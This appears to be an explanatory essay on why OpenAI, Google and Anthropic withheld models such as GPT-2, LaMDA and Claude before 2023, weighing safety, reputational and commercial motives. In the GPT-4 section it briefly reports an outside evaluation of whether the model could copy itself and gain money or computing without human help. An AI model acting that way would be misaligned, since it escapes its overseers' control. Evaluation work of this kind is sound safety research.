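# Why AI companies withheld models before 2023: safety, reputation or business interest

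## What did AI companies withhold before 2023, and why might they have done so?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each trained AI models that they withheld from the public, wholly or in part, for months or years. OpenAI was a research laboratory that had begun to sell its work, Google ran the dominant search engine, and Anthropic was a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees. All three cited safety as a reason, but outsiders were less sure. When OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model in 2019, some AI researchers thought it a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

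### The models and the ways of releasing them

A large language model is a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next word. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, and the result is stored in 1.5 billion numbers called parameters or weights. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, and since about 2020 the most capable ones have been language models trained further on dialogue. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's chatbot of that name drafted several replies to each message, discarded any that a filter marked as unsafe, and sent the best of the rest. Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, raised much the same questions about release.

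A developer can publish only a paper about a model. It can invite testers, as Google did in August 2022 with its AI Test Kitchen app, which opened first to small groups of users in the United States (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022). It can charge customers to send text to a model running on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It can also release a product to the public or let anybody download the model's weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges such options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. As developers move toward the open end, they mainly give up control. A company that runs the model itself can monitor users and cut them off, but people who have the weights can remove the filters, and the company cannot take the weights back.

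Some developers make a model available in steps, a practice called staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size, then one that was about a quarter of the full size. Staged release can fail if a model leaks. Solaiman notes that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, leaked 12 days after the company first let people use it online.

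Withholding means keeping a trained model, or full access to it, from the public for a time or indefinitely. A company can therefore sell use of a model while withholding the model itself, as OpenAI did when it charged for GPT-3 but kept the weights private. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which depends on whether people have the computers and skill to use what a developer has made available. ChatGPT was highly accessible because it was free and people only had to type to use it, although OpenAI never released its weights.

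| Date | Model | What the company held back | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI, text) | Full model, training data, training code | A paper and a small version; the full model in November 2019 |
| January 2020 | Meena (Google, chatbot) | The model and any public demonstration | A paper |
| May 2021 | LaMDA (Google, chatbot) | The model and general access | A paper in 2022; limited trials from August 2022 |
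| Spring 2022 (trained) | Claude (Anthropic, chatbot) | Public access | First deployments by March 2023 |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google, images) | Code and any public demonstration | A paper |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google, images) | Models, code and data | A paper and 1,600 test prompts |
| August 2022 (training finished) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, text) | The whole model | Public release in March 2023 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI, chatbot) | Weights | A free public product: the dividing line |

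ChatGPT's release divides the period because nobody knew beforehand how the public would respond to such a product. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI staff bet on how many users it would have in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million within five days. The people who made the decisions above the ChatGPT line in the table did not have this information.

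The stated reasons date from different times, which affects how far to trust them. OpenAI explained its GPT-2 decision on the day it announced the model, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Google's researchers did the same for Meena, in a post by Adiwardana and Luong (2020), *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, and for the two image generators. Anthropic's account of Claude, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and OpenAI's account of GPT-4, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), date from March 2023, when both companies were already releasing models and knew how ChatGPT had fared.

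Groups with no product to protect also withheld models. In a follow-up on GPT-2, OpenAI reported that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, GROVER, and withheld its larger versions. But Solaiman found that closed models became more common after GPT-2, that Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind accounted for more of the fully closed systems than anyone else, and that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open. Stronger models may call for more caution, but they are also the ones only large companies could afford to build, so the trend fits a commercial explanation about as well as one based on caution.

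### Six possible motives

*Catastrophic-risk concern* is the worry that releasing a model, or the race its release sets off, could harm a whole society or the world. Anthropic described both risks, warning that powerful systems might pursue dangerous goals and that competition might push companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. *Ordinary-harm concern* is the worry that a model could harm users and others through bias, abuse, toxic text or false information. OpenAI's list for GPT-2 is typical: misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing.

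*Reputational risk* is the loss a company expects if its model's output embarrasses it or weakens trust in its other products. The analyst Dexter Thillien, quoted by O'Brien (2023) in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, said this matters for Google in particular because a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". *Legal exposure* is the chance that somebody sues or penalises the company over training data or output. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's Imagen paper, mentions doubts about whether people whose material ends up in web-scraped data know of it or consented, but treats this as an ethical problem and doesn't discuss the law.

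*Cannibalization* happens when a new product takes revenue from the same company's existing one. Google earned most of its revenue from advertising next to search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at those advertisements. *Readiness* is whether a model is accurate, controllable and cheap enough to run as a product. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried a Google writing assistant built on LaMDA, told O'Brien that it impressed at first and then kept disappointing. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) reports that Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind but usually drew the wrong number beyond that.

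The accusation that companies withheld models for publicity fits GPT-2 at best, since OpenAI and Anthropic got no headlines in 2022 for holding back GPT-4 and Claude. Trade secrecy is a more plausible motive, and Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding code and training details. But secrecy explains why companies withheld weights better than why they withheld chat access, which reveals far less to rivals.

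### What "safety" meant

Company statements rarely separated these motives, largely because the word "safety" could cover more than one of them. The LaMDA paper is the clearest example. In it, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their safety work could be understood, at a high level, as "a process for AI value alignment". Alignment means making AI systems act on human values, and people who fear an AI catastrophe also use the term. The team's rules for LaMDA mostly concern ordinary harm, such as help with violence or self-harm, slurs, and false medical claims. But they also rule out gratuitous profanity, "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement", and anything a reader could take as a position for or against a political party. A partisan chatbot might do voters some harm, but it would certainly embarrass a company whose search engine serves voters of every party.

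Three paid raters then judged each of LaMDA's replies against these rules, and the researchers combined the judgements into one safety score. The raters' instructions defined an unsafe utterance as "harmful, biased, misinformative, incomprehensible, or otherwise undesirable", a definition that includes plain nonsense, which is a matter of readiness. Thoppilan and colleagues called the single score a key limitation because it made different objectives hard to separate. They also reported that LaMDA remained below human level on safety, but that result alone does not show whether the model had been giving dangerous advice or swearing.

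Google's use of the word "safety" broadened between 2021 and 2022. In May 2021, Google (2021) promised to hold LaMDA to high standards of "fairness, accuracy, safety, and privacy". By the 2022 paper, safety included fairness and much of accuracy. This need not have been deceptive, since using one filter for everything a company would rather not send is sensible engineering. But it means that when a company of this period gives "safety" as its reason for withholding a model, the reason is compatible with at least three of the motives.

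### Five questions that help tell the motives apart

The companies' actions around each decision are better evidence of their motives than the word they chose. The relevant details are which harm the company named, whether it published its methods anyway, whether it allowed limited access, what it did after a rival released a model, and who inside the company objected. The table lists the behaviour one would expect from a company with a single motive. These expectations are inferred from what each motive would make worthwhile, and no real company has only one motive.

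| Motive | Harm named | Methods published? | Limited access? | After a rival releases | Who objects inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk concern | Loss of control over AI, or a race | No, since papers help others catch up | Rarely, to trusted researchers | Holds if the model itself is the danger; may release if the fear was of starting a race | Safety researchers, to release |
| Ordinary-harm concern | Abuse, bias, false information | Often, without the weights | Yes, with monitoring | Holds until its fixes work | Ethics and policy staff, to release |
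| Reputational risk | Offensive or wrong answers | Yes, since papers bring credit | Only a narrow, tightly scripted trial | Releases, since lagging now embarrasses it too | Executives, to release; researchers, to delay |
| Legal exposure | Little in public; perhaps privacy | Yes, but vague about data | To few users, on strict terms | Waits to see whether anyone sues the rival | Lawyers, to release |
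| Cannibalization | Some other harm | No, if it sees the threat coming | Yes, away from the product at risk | Releases fast, since the revenue is at risk anyway | Managers of the older product, to release |
| Readiness | Errors, nonsense, running costs | Yes | Yes, since testers find faults | Keeps to its timetable | Product engineers, to a rushed date |

The harm a company names is the weakest evidence of its motive, because a company with any of the six motives can cite bias. It is stronger evidence when the company describes the harm in detail. The Imagen researchers, for example, reported that their model tended to depict people with lighter skin, matched professions to Western gender stereotypes, and produced pictures that raters liked less when they included people. A company looking for a pretext would have little need to publicise so many faults in its own work.

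What a company published helps show why it withheld its models. A company that feared a race to build more capable AI had reason not to share its methods with rival laboratories, and Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its work on AI capabilities for this reason. A company worried about spam could publish a paper with little risk, because spammers could download a finished model but could seldom afford to train one. Google published papers on Meena, LaMDA, Imagen and Parti, which suggests that fear of a race was not its reason for withholding them. The papers are also some evidence against the idea that Google feared its own new products would reduce its search advertising revenue, since firms with no such revenue to lose could read them too.

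A company that refuses even a small trial of a model is probably worried about something other than the volume of harm, such as embarrassment. Fifty testers cannot flood the internet with false news, and the company can revoke their accounts, but any one of them can post an embarrassing screenshot. Agreeing to a trial does not show which of these worries the company has. OpenAI allowed limited access early, sharing the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside research partners while the public had only the smaller ones. Google's trials came more than a year after it announced LaMDA.

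How a company responds to a rival's launch is the best evidence of why it withheld a model, because a wrong response costs money. A competitor's launch doesn't make the withheld model more accurate or less biased, so a company that held back over such faults should continue to do so. A company that held back to protect its reputation or the sales of its existing products should instead become more willing to release. But a company that feared starting a race may decide, once the race is on, that holding back no longer prevents anything. A sincere worry about misuse can also shrink when misusers have another tool; OpenAI cited the ability of others to train similar models when it released the second version of GPT-2. Releasing a model after a rival does is therefore not proof of bad faith, though it is stronger evidence of it if the company also drops checks it had earlier called necessary.

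Most of what outsiders know about objections inside AI companies comes from people who left or who spoke to reporters, often after a quarrel. O'Brien notes that Google pushed out prominent researchers who were examining the risks of such models. According to the passage that Willison quoted, many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched, so a lack of objections from staff does not necessarily mean they approved of a release.

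### Several motives at once

A company can have all six motives at once, and different people in it can have different ones. The Imagen researchers gave misuse, tainted training data, social bias and poor pictures of people as reasons for not releasing the model, without ranking them. In such a case, it is more useful to ask which motives were but-for motives, those without which the decision would have been different, than which was "real". Suppose Google had feared both wrong answers and lost advertising. If it would have released a perfectly accurate LaMDA, inaccuracy was a but-for motive, and lost advertising alone was not enough to prevent release. Inaccuracy was not a but-for motive if Google would have withheld the accurate version too, even if its engineers were sincerely concerned about wrong answers.

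The test has a known weakness when two motives are each strong enough to block a release alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither passes the test, even though together they fully explain the decision. The answer can also vary with the kind of access. Fear of misuse might keep a model's weights off the internet, while running costs keep a chatbot from the public. Historians also cannot rerun a decision with one motive removed. ChatGPT's launch is the nearest thing to such an experiment, because it removed the risk of going first without fixing the faults of any withheld model.

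## Did fear of catastrophe hold back any model?

Fear of catastrophe probably held back Claude in 2022, and by one insider's account it also delayed OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 by some months. With GPT-2, the fear was mostly about later models. In its papers and posts on LaMDA, Google named harms other than catastrophe. The evidence is strongest for Claude, but it comes largely from Anthropic's own founders, mostly in statements they made after ChatGPT had made it look as though the decision had lost Anthropic business.

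### GPT-2 as a rehearsal

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months in 2019. Its early announcements slightly understated the sizes of the smaller versions, so the table uses the corrected figures.

| Month (2019) | Parameters | What came with it | What OpenAI said about the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text | Larger versions might help people produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk |
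| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models | More than five groups had told OpenAI of replicating GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous version's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

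The harms that OpenAI named in February were mostly ordinary. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in a discussion reported by VentureBeat that they weren't highly confident people would use the model more for good than for harm. This position puts the burden of proof on releasing the model, but it doesn't assume that GPT-2 was especially dangerous.

Some people at OpenAI did have larger harms in mind. The fullest account of their thinking is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people saying that the company shouldn't release GPT-2 before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also recalled generating fake news about Brexit in an airport a month or two later and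 being startled by how good it was. A fake-news campaign that swung an election would harm a whole society, so the line between ordinary and catastrophic harm is unclear here. But OpenAI's announcement presented GPT-2 as something that would make existing abuses cheaper, a very different harm from the loss of control over AI that worried some of its staff.

That worry played a part because of the models OpenAI expected to build next. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought that if researchers didn't change their publishing habits while doing so still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready to five years later, when it would be very important. Another member of the policy team also spoke of symbolism. These are recollections, but OpenAI had written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.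 Its conduct in late 2019 also fits these accounts. By November other groups had released larger language models, so withholding the last version of GPT-2 no longer prevented much. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, explaining that it wanted to give developers of future powerful models a test case of a complete staged release.

Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to Zeus News. The critics had some evidence, since OpenAI illustrated its announcement with a story about English-speaking unicorns and acknowledged in a footnote that it had picked its samples by hand. One researcher quoted by Shevlane mocked the idea that GPT-2 had become dangerous by improving on the previous best score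 for predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points. However, people who worked on AI policy were largely positive about the decision, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later noted.

GPT-2 was a real advance, however. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls spending part of 2016 looking through a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's unicorn story. Shevlane argues that a laboratory in this position can hardly avoid being accused of hype. A powerful new ability earns researchers credit and also creates the risk, so anyone who warns of the risk seems to be claiming the credit.

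Shevlane's interviews also show that OpenAI did want attention. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others read it and decided that OpenAI should speak first and frame the discussion. The critics were right that OpenAI was managing its publicity, but much of that publicity promoted an argument about publishing. Over the following nine months, OpenAI negotiated with four research organisations over access to the larger versions and watched internet forums for signs of abuse. A wish for headlines does little to explain this work, because OpenAI already had them.

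### What OpenAI found about misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's follow-up report, describes that monitoring. The team divided possible misusers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as those that work for states. It then watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. These people showed little technical understanding and had largely lost interest by mid-May.

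Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to the media attention that followed the February announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was watching for. Any company that explains why it is withholding a model faces this problem, because misusers can learn from the explanation what the model might be good for.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence about the most capable group, because OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of its partners, had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI could conclude only that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it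 had thought.

The delay may have helped prevent misuse, so the lack of misuse does not show that the original fear was insincere. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model comparable to the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for about four to seven months. Training a copy would have cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in rented computing. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had made one and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The team behind GROVER, a similar model, released its largest version in September, before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

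In August, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 before it had solved the problems it had named. In the same post, it reported a study by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI said these findings made it more cautious about releasing models. It also said a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, whereas existing ones managed about 90% to 95%. But since February, others had become able to build such models, and OpenAI had seen little abuse. Both are sensible reasons to release a model if the worry is misuse.

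### GPT-3 and GPT-4: mixed reasons

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, gives better evidence of fear about catastrophe. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples, so some researchers saw it as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad mental abilities of a human. Cameron told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed the paper because of concerns about AGI. The company also tried to make the paper dull by filling it with graphs and analysis, giving little prominence to examples of the model's writing, and publishing no accompanying blog post.

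Cameron did not spell out the concern. Shevlane infers that it was the fear, common among people who worry about AGI, that AI's abilities will improve faster than researchers learn to make it safe. An impressive paper could contribute to that by encouraging rivals to build larger models. The delay risked letting another group publish first, and Cameron remembered the wait as nerve-racking, but also said that a delay of months "doesn't really count". This account is one person's recollection, given under a pseudonym, about the timing of a paper.

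In June 2020 OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights. OpenAI said in its announcement that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, that the model was too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and that it could respond to misuse by cutting off access. Cameron describes a less orderly start, in which some researchers built an internal service in early 2020 so that more colleagues could try GPT-3, and people then noticed that it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" because of its agreement with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019.

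The safety and business reasons for withholding a model mostly favored the same decision. A company that makes every user go through its own computers can both block spammers and charge for access. Shevlane notes this overlap and avoids claiming that OpenAI chose paid access mainly for safety. Revenue alone would have justified keeping the weights private, and preventing misuse might have too, so the decision is not evidence of which one OpenAI cared about more.

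The two aims conflicted over publicity. Researchers who feared a race wanted GPT-3 to attract little attention, but a product needs customers. In July 2020, nearly two months after the paper's quiet release, early users began to post demonstrations online, including some in which GPT-3 wrote working software, and web searches for the model rose sharply. Leahy, who by then studied such models full-time, told Shevlane that most researchers had thought it silly to keep making models larger until OpenAI proved otherwise. He thought this was potentially among the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. So OpenAI delayed its paper and made it duller because it feared a race, but it still launched the product, which undid much of the effect.

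OpenAI expressed a fear of catastrophe in its own documents on GPT-4. The company's staff and outside experts tested the model during the seven months between the end of training and its release in March 2023. Much of the testing concerned ordinary harms such as abusive text and dangerous advice. But one outside group, the Alignment Research Center, also checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computers without human help, and found it ineffective at this. In the document accompanying the model, OpenAI wrote that it had spent months on safety work before the launch partly because of the risk of speeding up an AI race.

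According to the same document, OpenAI asked expert forecasters what would reduce the risk of a race, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would help, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. Concern about a race seems to account for some of the seven months that GPT-4 spent in testing, though a careful company worried only about ordinary harm might have taken nearly as long.

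OpenAI also kept secret how it had built GPT-4, including the model's size and training data, and cited both competition and safety. When *The Verge* asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, about this in March 2023, he said that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years, given how powerful he expected AI to become. His ranking is more believable than most official explanations of the period because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the commercial motive, and putting safety first would have sounded better. It applies only to the secrecy about methods, not to the months of testing.

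### Claude and the fear of starting a race

Anthropic disclosed its decision to hold back Claude no later than 8 March 2023, when it wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These details take up two sentences of a passage on why the company rarely published work that made AI more capable and was careful about demonstrating such work. Anthropic said there that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It did not mention a race in that passage, though it warned of one elsewhere in the post.

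Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since been more explicit. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME*, that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". In February 2026 he told a podcast, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build such systems safely. He said the race had begun once another company released a chatbot, and Anthropic could then release its own. He thought the world had probably gained "a few months" and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

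The accounts differ on when training ended. Anthropic gave spring 2022, while Perrigo wrote that the company had just finished training in the summer and that ChatGPT followed about three months after the decision, which would put the decision around the end of August. Both dates can be right because developers train a chatbot in stages. Anthropic may well have had a first version in the spring and, by the summer, the much better one that Amodei had to decide about. Anthropic's date is more reliable for the first version because the company published that date within a year. Amodei's "few months" fits the later date because it matches the time between the decision and ChatGPT's release.

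Slight evidence suggests that the policy was older than ChatGPT. A commentator who discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 recalled years later that the company meant to build frontier models for safety research, but to wait for someone else to release a comparable model first. That memory may be imperfect, but it agrees with the reason Anthropic gave in March 2023. Worry about Claude's mistakes would not explain a policy that depended on what others had released.

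ChatGPT's release did nothing to fix Claude's faults, so Anthropic's decision to release Claude afterwards also counts against the idea that it had held the model back because of them. That decision fits a fear of starting a race, but it fits equally well with Anthropic not having realised how much people wanted a chatbot.

Amodei cannot have known how much he would sacrifice by waiting to release Claude. In 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and OpenAI's own staff did not foresee it. He could still have had reason to fear a race. He said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were, and a public Claude could have alarmed them into hurrying even if it had attracted few ordinary users.

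#### Was Anthropic able to launch it?

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic could not have served many users. It had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. Tom Brown, one of its founders, discussed the period in an August 2025 podcast. Summify's summary of the podcast attributes the delay to uncertainty about Claude's effect on society and to underdeveloped infrastructure for serving it to users. The summary is weaker evidence than Brown's own words would be, but the infrastructure explanation deserves some weight because it apparently came from a founder and is less flattering than fear of an arms race.

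A shortage of computing capacity better explains why Anthropic released no mass product than why it released no product at all. A company short of computers can open a waiting list or admit a thousand testers, as Google did with LaMDA in August 2022. Anthropic already had Claude working in the messaging program Slack by mid-2022. If a lack of servers had been the only obstacle, a small public trial would have been the natural next step.

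Another possibility is that Anthropic had not yet decided to sell anything. In an interview transcribed in Thompson's *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, another founder, recalled setting up the product team himself and having to persuade his colleagues that Anthropic should do more than research. Brown said in a passage of the podcast transcribed by Glasp that in the early days the founders did not know whether they would make a product, or what it would look like. Neither gave a date, so it's unclear how far the company had got by August 2022. Anthropic was also under little pressure to earn money then, because the cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million in it that spring.

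This explanation has decent evidence behind it, but it partly overlaps with Anthropic's own. The founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought it did not put safety first, and some of their reluctance to build a product probably came from the same worries as their reluctance to release Claude. The explanation does weaken the idea that Anthropic had a finished product and a launch plan and stopped at the last moment.

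Anthropic was also less secretive than a company worried only about a race would have been. In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described how Anthropic's researchers had trained a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. They also released many of those judgements publicly, so rivals could learn from both the method and the data. Anthropic later defended research on this technique as safety work, while acknowledging that people in the field disputed this because the technique also made models more valuable.

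Without fear of a race, Anthropic would probably have given Claude at least a small public trial in the second half of 2022. That fear explains the decision to withhold Claude better than any other motive, and it is the only one that explains Anthropic's later remark about the gap to public models. Even without that fear, Anthropic probably would not have launched Claude on the scale of ChatGPT, because a company of 50 people with no established product team would have struggled to manage such a launch.

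#### Did OpenAI hurry because of Claude?

Some people in the AI safety community have suggested that the decision to withhold Claude backfired because OpenAI's staff knew about the model. In the strongest version of this claim, someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration and was impressed, which largely led to ChatGPT. This is conjecture, and the commentator who proposed it on an internet forum gave it a probability of only about 30%.

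Some reporting supports a weaker version of the claim. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders told employees in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. The staff used a model they already had, so ChatGPT didn't depend on anything learned from Claude, but the rumours may well have affected its timing.

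If so, Anthropic gave the world less extra time than Amodei believes, because Claude put pressure on a competitor even without a public release. A public launch in September would presumably have added to that pressure. This is no reason to doubt that the decision was sincere, since Amodei could hardly have withheld Claude to provoke OpenAI. But it does suggest that a company that fears a race has to keep a model secret as well as unreleased, which is difficult when its founders used to work with its main rival's employees.

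### Google published its methods and kept its products

No Google document or insider account covered here gives catastrophic risk as a reason for holding back LaMDA. The researchers who built it wrote about bias, false statements and harmful advice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, comes closest. He told *The New York Times* that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release something that might cause harm. Hinton himself feared catastrophe, but he did not say that Google's managers did, and the harm he mentioned could equally mean bad medical advice from a chatbot.

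Google's publications are harder to reconcile with a fear of starting a race. In 2017 its researchers described the Transformer, the neural network design that OpenAI later used in GPT-2 and its successors. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model built on the Transformer, for anyone to download. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI did not expect Google to be unusually cautious about release in 2019.

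Google's researchers were mainly trying to improve machine translation when they wrote the Transformer paper, and they could not have known what others would build with it, so the paper is weak evidence of what Google feared in 2021. The LaMDA paper is much better evidence because Google published it in January 2022, when OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for a year and a half and the value of large language models was clear. The paper gave the model's size (137 billion parameters), the amount of text used in training (1.56 trillion words) and the computing required (1,024 of Google's own chips for about 58 days). OpenAI left all such details out of its report on GPT-4 the following year.

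Few organisations could afford to follow a recipe like that, and those that could were the rivals that would take part in any race. Yet Google guarded the chatbot more closely than the recipe. Rivals would have learned much less from the chatbot, but any member of the public could have got it to say something false or offensive. That choice fits concern about ordinary harm, reputation or readiness.

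Google may have had little choice about publishing. Shevlane explains that AI researchers build their careers on published papers, which even companies consider in hiring and promotion. A laboratory that stopped publishing risked losing its best people to one that hadn't. So some of Google's managers might have feared a race and allowed the papers anyway. But if that fear did not outweigh concerns about recruitment, it is unlikely to have kept a valuable product off the market.

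Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, spoke more openly about large dangers than any other executive in the Google group. DeepMind developed its models separately from the team behind LaMDA. Hassabis told *TIME* in January 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", and he compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He also suggested that AI companies might soon have to publish less. DeepMind had described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a paper but had not released it. But Hassabis explained that delay by saying DeepMind was still working on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources.

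## Why did Google say its chatbot was not ready?

Google said it held back LaMDA and its forerunner, Meena, because they did not meet its standards for safety and fairness. Google's own researchers measured faults in LaMDA. But those faults do not explain why Google refused even a small outside trial of Meena, and other companies later succeeded with chatbots that had many of the same faults. When Google's executives called the chatbots "not ready", they were judging how many faults they could accept, and they accepted fewer than their rivals did.

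### From side project to start-up

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Fox Business. It relies on Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, and on unnamed sources.

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. He and his colleagues kept it out of public view until January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as Meena. Human judges assessed whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions, compared with 86% for people and at most 56% for the other chatbots tested, several of which were already open to the public.

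The scores did not cover safety. The researchers never encouraged anyone to provoke Meena, and they did not publish a count of its offensive or harmful replies. In the accompanying post, Adiwardana and Luong said Google was not offering a demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. But they added that Google was considering publishing the model itself and might do so in the coming months to help other researchers, which it did not do. A company worried mainly about misuse should have been more willing to allow a demonstration, because it would keep control of the model, so the post suggests that Google had not yet decided what its main concern was.

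Meena's team then asked to release the chatbot in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Nemade, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman later gave a vaguer explanation, saying that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, which could have included reasons other than safety.

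Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the project. The team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer tried to put it into Google Assistant, a voice-controlled helper that more than 500 million people used every month. Fox Business reports that the Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but that executives did not demonstrate it publicly.

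In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference. He played two recorded conversations in which the chatbot answered questions as if it were Pluto and then a paper aeroplane. Researchers had shown Pichai the chatbot at the last minute, then prepared the recordings only days before the conference. Google evidently wanted credit for LaMDA, but using recordings avoided the risk of an unplanned reply.

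De Freitas and Shazeer grew frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. If Google had had a clear list of faults, he could have promised a release once the two had fixed them. The report mentions no such offer, which suggests that Google had no agreed standard for LaMDA to meet. The two left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Shazeer later said they had decided that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

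### How Google's AI Principles worked

Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a US military project that used AI to identify possible drone targets. The principles list seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing AI for safety, and four kinds of AI that Google said it would not build, including weapons.

Any team could ask for a review of its project, and reviewers also looked for projects themselves. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, reviewers usually decided which principles applied, weighed the likely benefits and harms, and consulted experts on matters such as privacy and security. They also treated earlier decisions as precedents. The team that made the initial assessments included ethicists, social scientists, human-rights specialists and lawyers. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible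 innovation*, reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or turn it down. If a new use of AI might affect several products, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business executives, made the final decision.

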